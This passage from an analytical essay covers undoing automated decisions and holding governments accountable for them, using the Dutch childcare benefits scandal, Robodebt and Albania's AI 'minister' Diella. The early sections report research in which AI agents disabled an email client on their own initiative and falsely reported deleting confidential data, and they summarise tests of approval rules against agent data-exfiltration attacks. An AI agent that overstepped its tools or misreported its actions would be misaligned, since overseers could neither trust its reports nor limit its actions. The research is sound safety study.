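- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

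A sent email fails the last condition even if the agent deletes it from every server, since the recipient may have read it. Leaked data fails it too, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Other people's reactions are even harder to undo. If Marta sold her furniture after reading the agency's letter, withdrawing the letter would not get her furniture back.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted the new row. Restoring an old copy of a file likewise erased later edits. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

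Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. They placed 203 outside the safest class, including 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, he chose the same class for 75 and a less reversible one for 67. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count outsiders who might have seen the change.

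An agent's report that it has undone something does not prove that it has. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks in a live environment. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

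The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined in agents with long-term memory, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. *POLAR* (2026) criticises two earlier transaction systems because people can check a rollback only after it has run. Stopping an agent just before a step that nobody can undo is safer. For example, the agency could let its system prepare every letter and every hold, but keep them in a queue for two days.

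It is hard to know when an agent should stop for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule that requires approval when an agent tries to send something outside after reading data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. In recordings of 29 successful attacks, this rule would have paused the relevant action every time, compared with 18 times for a rule that requires approval before any change. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the other rule. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and nobody tested whether a person would have refused approval. The agency also cannot count on agents to ask unprompted. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained models learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

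### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state has spent years trying to undo wrongful decisions about childcare benefit. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to pick applications for officials to check, and for several years Dutch citizenship was one of the model's indicators. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. A parent who had lost a document or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and debts often reached tens of thousands of euros. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but people wrote the all-or-nothing rule, and officials and courts applied it.

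About 69,000 parents applied for redress before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government says it had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is €40,400. Money is the easiest thing to return, and Australia also repaid debts collected under its Robodebt scheme. The official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), lists the aims as recognising the injustice, compensating parents for mistakes, paying for damage and helping families move on, but not restoring them to their earlier circumstances.

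Undoing the decision would be impossible for many families, even if they got their money back ten years later. Some lost their homes or jobs, relationships broke down, and children grew up in poverty. Courts also placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, although it is uncertain how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

A fixed minimum is quick to pay because nobody has to prove a loss, but it gives the same €30,000 to a parent who repaid €2,000 they didn't owe and to one whose losses were many times greater. Parents with further damage can claim more. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government has followed a commission's advice and simplified this process into two routes with standard amounts, and it calculates complicated losses individually.

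The repair is unfinished. On 3 July 2026 the staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), a junior finance minister, told parliament that the operation was moving towards completion but still changing. A recent ruling by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and press reports of possible overcompensation had raised new questions. If some parents have received too much, the government must either accept the loss or ask victims of wrongful repayment demands to repay money again.

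### When undoing does harm

The Dutch scandal began when the tax authority reversed payments it had already made. The state pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount later, so every payment is provisional. Parents had already spent the money on childcare when the authority demanded it back. The agency could reverse its decision easily, but doing so was a disaster for the people who had relied on it. The risk is large because more than six million households depend on the Dutch benefits service, according to the staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

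One answer is to let the agency correct mistakes in a claimant's favour at any time, but give it only a year to reclaim money that it paid in error, except in cases of fraud. The agency would lose some money this way, but it can spread the loss over its whole budget, whereas a family may have to bear it all at once.

Keeping a decision open also takes time. If the trial of the office closures delayed a good plan and cost $3 million of its $10 million gain, the stoppable version would be worth 0.6 × 7 − 1, or $3.2 million, which is still more than the permanent plan's $2 million. The delay would have to cost half the gain before the two were equal. But this calculation adds together everyone's gains and losses, and the people who wait for a useful change may not be the people the trial protects.

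Some decisions are valuable because they are final. If the agency writes off Marta's debt but can reinstate it whenever a new search recommends it, she still cannot safely sign a lease. An adoption or an election result that officials could reopen every month would hardly serve its purpose. A penalty on irreversible actions would lower the score of all such decisions.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the agency spends three months testing a cautious correction to the system's objective while the old version keeps running, some claimants will lose their homes, and correcting the system later won't get those homes back.

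## How could elected bodies answer for choices that no person made?

Whether to keep the old objective running while the agency tests a new one is a political decision. Some people benefit from speed and others from delay, and officials have no special authority to choose between them. In a democracy, elected politicians should answer for such choices. They may also be the right people to answer for the March schedule, even though no person picked it.

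### From voters to machine, and back

Political scientists describe parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. Voters elect a parliament, parliament keeps a government in office, ministers direct officials, and the agency's officials have a system pick the schedule. Accountability runs the other way, from those who were given power to those who gave it. The three parts of accountability in Bovens's definition (explanation, judgement and consequences) can each fail at any link in the chain.

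| Link | Explanation | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and officials | The system produces a score, which is not a justification | Officials have no separate measure of true value | Officials can change or stop the system but cannot punish it |
| Officials and minister | Officials leave out unwelcome advice | The minister lacks the expertise to doubt them | The officials have changed jobs or retired |
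| Minister and parliament | The minister repeats what officials told her | Her party's majority protects her | She resigns and the objective stays the same |
| Parliament and voters | Few people read parliamentary reports | One vote has to cover every issue | The next election may be years away |

Only the first row is new, but it makes the others worse, since a minister cannot tell parliament what her officials do not know. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the political scientist Madalina Busuioc applies Bovens's definition to algorithms in public bodies and finds problems with information, explanation and consequences. Officials have always known more than the parliaments that question them, but when they use a complex model, which the supplier may also keep secret, they may not know enough to explain their own decisions. The model's designers also make value judgments,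 such as which kind of error is worse, that a politician would otherwise have to defend in public.

When the stakes are high, Busuioc favours models that people can interpret. At the agency, such a model would let a committee see that the score gives no weight to hardship. It would not fully explain the March schedule, because even with a simple score, the best-scoring of a million plans can be surprising.

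### Algocracy and accountability sinks

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government that algorithms organise and constrain. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the procedures that produce them. On this view, an algorithm may produce better results and still lack legitimacy. Danaher considers whether people could resist such systems or adapt to them, and doubts that either would fully work.

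A voter who wants to know how a human bureaucracy calculates benefits can usually find an official who understands it, even if few voters do. But if the only available answer is that the schedule scored highest, neither the voter nor the official understands why it was a good idea.

Congress gives American agencies wide powers largely because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to new circumstances. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency undermines this justification when it hands decisions to a system its own staff do not understand. They still want agencies to use automation where it adds to that expertise.

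In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops the people affected by a decision from influencing the system that made it. For example, when an airline removes a passenger from an overbooked flight, the passenger complains to a gate attendant who cannot change the policy, and nobody who could change it hears the complaint. Accountability sinks existed long before AI, but an algorithm makes a convenient one. Nguyen and colleagues draw on Vesa and Tienari, who argue that some organisations present AI as objective and free of human influence to protect themselves from consequences.

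### The case that existing law can cope

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic, arguing that American agencies can use machine learning responsibly without breaking existing law on delegation, due process, discrimination or transparency. When Congress delegates power, for example, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A learning algorithm cannot run until someone states its objective mathematically, and that statement is more precise than most statutes. In later work on transparency, they argue that an agency can usually give adequate reasons by disclosing the objective, the data and the tests it ran, without explaining the mathematics behind each result.

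American administrative law may even help with the agency's main fault, which is that it left hardship out of the objective. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, and hardship might count as one. But a court might not treat the choice of an objective as a rule it can review, and the statute might require the agency to consider only recovery.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision was to adopt the objective, people made it and can defend it in the ordinary way, as Coglianese and Lehr suppose. Calo and Citron's complaint applies if the decision was the March schedule, because the people with legal power to decide did not exercise judgement about it. The objective, "Recover as much money as possible", is easy to understand, but nobody at the agency knew what it would lead to. For a parliament, the objective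 is the more useful place to start, because members can debate it without understanding a forecasting model.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much human conduct can lie behind an automated decision. It used a simple averaging rule, without a wide search or machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a year, so the system divided the year's income evenly among 26 fortnights.

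Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system averaged her A$26,000 income over the whole year, which came to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and said so. Unless she could find old payslips or bank statements to prove otherwise, the government sent her a bill.

TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports that the government unlawfully claimed about $1.2 billion (apparently US dollars, or about A$1.76 billion) from 433,000 people, and had collected roughly A$750 million of it. A later inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

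Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings, which remained unpublished, and kept billing other people the same way. This was an accountability sink in Davies's sense, because people could get their own debts corrected without changing the rule.

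In late 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money and settle a class action just as the trial was due to start. Scott Morrison had been the minister for social services when the scheme began and was by then prime minister. He apologised in parliament but, as TRT World notes, did not admit legal liability. Without a trial, people could still see the scheme as an expensive mistake for which no particular person was to blame.

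A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022, with the power to compel witnesses and documents. Its 2023 report found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not reveal the problem. The report named people:

- Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the proposal no longer needed a change in the law.
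- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.
- Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

In a sealed section, the Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* (2024), the anti-corruption commission said that the Royal Commission had already explored the six people's conduct and that a second inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its head had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt,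 Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

The second inquiry added findings of serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015, during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding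 NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) claims that the report clears him of misleading Cabinet.

The scheme had seemed to be nobody's fault, but once investigators could demand documents and testimony, they could assign much of the blame, though not all of it. Two inquiries reached different conclusions about the same minister. If he can rely on his department's advice and that advice is misleading, he has a good excuse, and the chain of accountability between officials and minister has broken.

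Forcing people to talk also made it harder to prosecute them. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. A parliament that wants a full explanation may have to accept milder consequences for the people who give it. In Robodebt the public did not get the full explanation either, because 39 witnesses gave evidence in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that a similar body in New South Wales held public hearings and that courts still convicted several of the politicians who gave evidence there.

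The documents also mattered to victims, who returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

Elected bodies might learn less from documents about a wide search than about the averaging rule. Anyone can check that rule by hand, and lawyers saw the problem with it before the scheme started. No agency memo could have described the March schedule in advance, though one could well have warned that the objective ignored hardship.

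### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to Diella, a computer program. It had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website, e-Albania. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that a presidential decree authorised Rama to create a virtual ministry, and that he made Diella responsible for overseeing public procurement and fighting corruption.

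Rama promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. In Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, Rama says that Diella processes data quickly and that he is not delegating final decisions. If that is right, parliament can question the people who make those decisions, and Diella's ministerial title adds nothing. But if officials routinely followed Diella's assessments, they would have the same difficulty as the agency's official who signs a schedule she does not understand.

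The people who build and run a machine may have relatives to favour, even though the machine has none. Prosecutors put the director of the agency that developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that no court has convicted anyone.

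*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that after a year, Diella's role in tenders was still in development and nobody had been named as legally responsible for it, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would judge bids. Only Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has taken the government to court over its appearance. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), she had agreed to appear as the website's assistant but not as a minister, and she wants €1 million from the government and Rama. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue. Bisha could easily identify defendants because she was suing the people who had used the software.

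Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania created Diella to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. A system that flagged suspicious bids could help by giving parliament better information. But a program loses nothing by resigning, so a person would still have to face the consequences.

### Do voters blame politicians less when a machine decided?

Elections would be a weaker check on politicians if voters excused them for a machine's errors. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* offers some evidence that voters might. In this survey experiment, 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame to government authorities for an administrative error when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame.

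American experiments suggest the opposite. In two survey experiments with three representative samples, people did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm's advice or more for ignoring it. Respondents who generally trusted elites even blamed a judge more if they thought the judge had handed responsibility to the algorithm. The studies differ in country, type of official and the algorithm's role, so they do not directly contradict each other. Neither measured how people vote after a real scandal.

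The effect may not be specific to machines. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* cites a growing body of research suggesting that attention shifts away from elected politicians when people can identify the official who carried out a policy. An algorithm with a name and a face might also draw attention away from politicians.

If voters blame a government even modestly less for a machine's mistakes than for a person's, that could change what governments choose. Suppose the governing party loses five points of support over a benefits scandal if caseworkers caused it, but three if a machine did. If caseworkers carry a 10% risk of a scandal, the party's expected loss is half a point. With the machine, the expected loss is smaller as long as the risk is below 16.7%, so the party could gain from using a system that causes up to two-thirds more scandals.

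### Office-holders who answer regardless of fault

Even if an inquiry with full powers found that everyone took reasonable care over the March schedule, elected bodies could still arrange for someone to answer for it.

Under the oldest arrangement, a minister answers for whatever her department does. Cranefield and Oren describe a stricter version in ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Both versions provide a person who can be questioned and can lose office, and losing office need not imply blame.

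It can also encourage care. With the quantilizer's risk of 1 in 1,000 a month, a minister who serves four years has about a 4.7% chance of having to answer for a harmful schedule. If her agency took the best of a million plans, she would almost certainly have to answer for one in her first month. She would have a strong reason to choose the quantilizer, even if nobody could show she had been careless. The disadvantage, which Cranefield and Oren take from earlier research, is that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious about change.

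Resignation can easily become a formality. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, his party came first, and he led the next government. Voters had a chance to judge him, but the resignation itself did him little harm. A minister could also appoint a junior "AI lead" to resign in her place, or delay releasing the eviction figures until she had moved to another post. The duty to answer would work better if an outside body decided when it applied.

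### Objectives that parliament votes on

Parliament could write the objective into law. The law might count each eviction as a loss of $20,000, forbid holds on people in hospital, and require a new vote before anyone changed either rule. Voters could then see which members had supported which values. In Bovens's sense, only a vote to amend the objective after harm had occurred would count as accountability, because the first vote comes before the conduct in question.

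This arrangement would be hard for legislators, who often agree on vague wording because they disagree about what it should mean. They might easily pass "recover debts fairly" but struggle to agree on a number for how much an eviction should count against a plan. If parliament passed the vague version, officials or a contractor would choose the numbers, and the vote would not really settle how debts were recovered.

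Precise rules can still allow harmful choices. If the law allowed at most 500 holds a month, the search would look for the 500 most profitable, which might fall on the people least able to respond. Parliament would have to see the resulting schedules and amend the law regularly. A majority that expected to lose the next election might want to lock in its objective. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, in *Ad Machina*, hypothesise that people are more willing to let AI make government decisions when the party they oppose holds power.

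A system can also change after people have approved it. In October 2026 Australia's ombudsman criticised an algorithm that determines how much home care older people get. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, official information gave the impression that trials and consultations had covered the current model, when they had covered earlier versions. Any vote on an objective would need to name the exact version of the system and lapse when the agency replaced that version.

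### Published plans and independent audits

Publishing rejected plans would help explain a choice, but a parliamentary committee would learn as little from a list of top-scoring plans as the tribunal did in Marta's case. The committee would do better to choose a few alternative objectives itself, have the agency rescore the plans under each one, and require the minister to explain the differences in writing.

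Agencies may publish little even when the law requires disclosure. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 government agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that all 23 published the general information required by the freedom-of-information scheme, but only four disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Ten did not mention it. One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, but other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically.

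An independent auditor can examine records that an agency does not publish. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to make such records reliable when several AI agents and people act together. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in a log that nobody can alter without being detected. After an accident, the auditor removes a suspected cause, reruns the events, and checks whether the harm still happens. If either of two commands would have caused the harm on its own, each gets a responsibility score of one half.

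Under this method, a participant is culpable only if it broke a duty registered in advance and the breach affected the outcome. In the agency's case, an auditor could establish that the objective led to the evictions and still find nobody culpable, because no duty to consider hardship had been registered. Du and Chen intend their findings as evidence for human and legal judgement, so parliament would still have to decide whether the registered duties were adequate. The audit also misses any influence outside the recorded messages, such as a manager's remark in a corridor, and exact reruns require the original models and settings.

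Auditors can fail for ordinary reasons. During Robodebt, the welfare department paid the consultancy PwC nearly A$1 million to help with the scheme's problems but never received a final report. Wilson misled the Ombudsman during a separate investigation. It would be harder for an agency to influence or mislead an auditor that it can't choose or dismiss and that can demand documents. Even then, someone has to act on the findings. The Ombudsman's report on home care found that the responsible agency had not implemented the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on transparency.

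### Expiry dates and compensation funds

Parliament could authorise the agency's system for two years, after which it would stop unless members voted to renew it. The agency could run a trial period for its own purposes, but an expiry date would force it to return to Parliament. Members could then judge the system, with a real consequence, because the system would end if they did nothing.

Legislators may renew expiring powers out of habit. When 16 surveillance powers in the United States' Patriot Act of 2001 came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An agency can also make expiry impractical by dismissing the caseworkers who could do the job without the machine.

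Parliament would learn little from a clean record. A system with a 1 in 100 risk of a harmful schedule each month, ten times the quantilizer's risk, would have about a 79% chance of producing none in two years. Members would learn more by examining a sample of the chosen schedules than by asking whether anything had gone wrong.

A compensation fund helps claimants without waiting for any of this. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect after a failure: putting the matter right, sanctioning those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that it will not happen again. A fund provides only compensation, though it might also put some pressure on the agency to prevent harm if the money comes from the agency's own budget. If a harmful schedule costs $2.4 million to put right, the expected cost at the quantilizer's risk is $2,400 a month, which a large agency would hardly notice.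 If the agency instead took the best of a million plans, it would owe about $2.4 million nearly every month.

The agency could come to treat those payments as a routine cost, especially if the treasury covered them. It could also set conditions that few claimants met, or require claimants to give up other claims. Robodebt's first settlement repaid people but ended the case before a trial could test the evidence. If payments end a case early, people may accept that nobody was to blame before anyone has investigated. To avoid this, parliament could let the fund pay claimants at once, without a finding of fault, while an inquiry with the power to demand documents continued.
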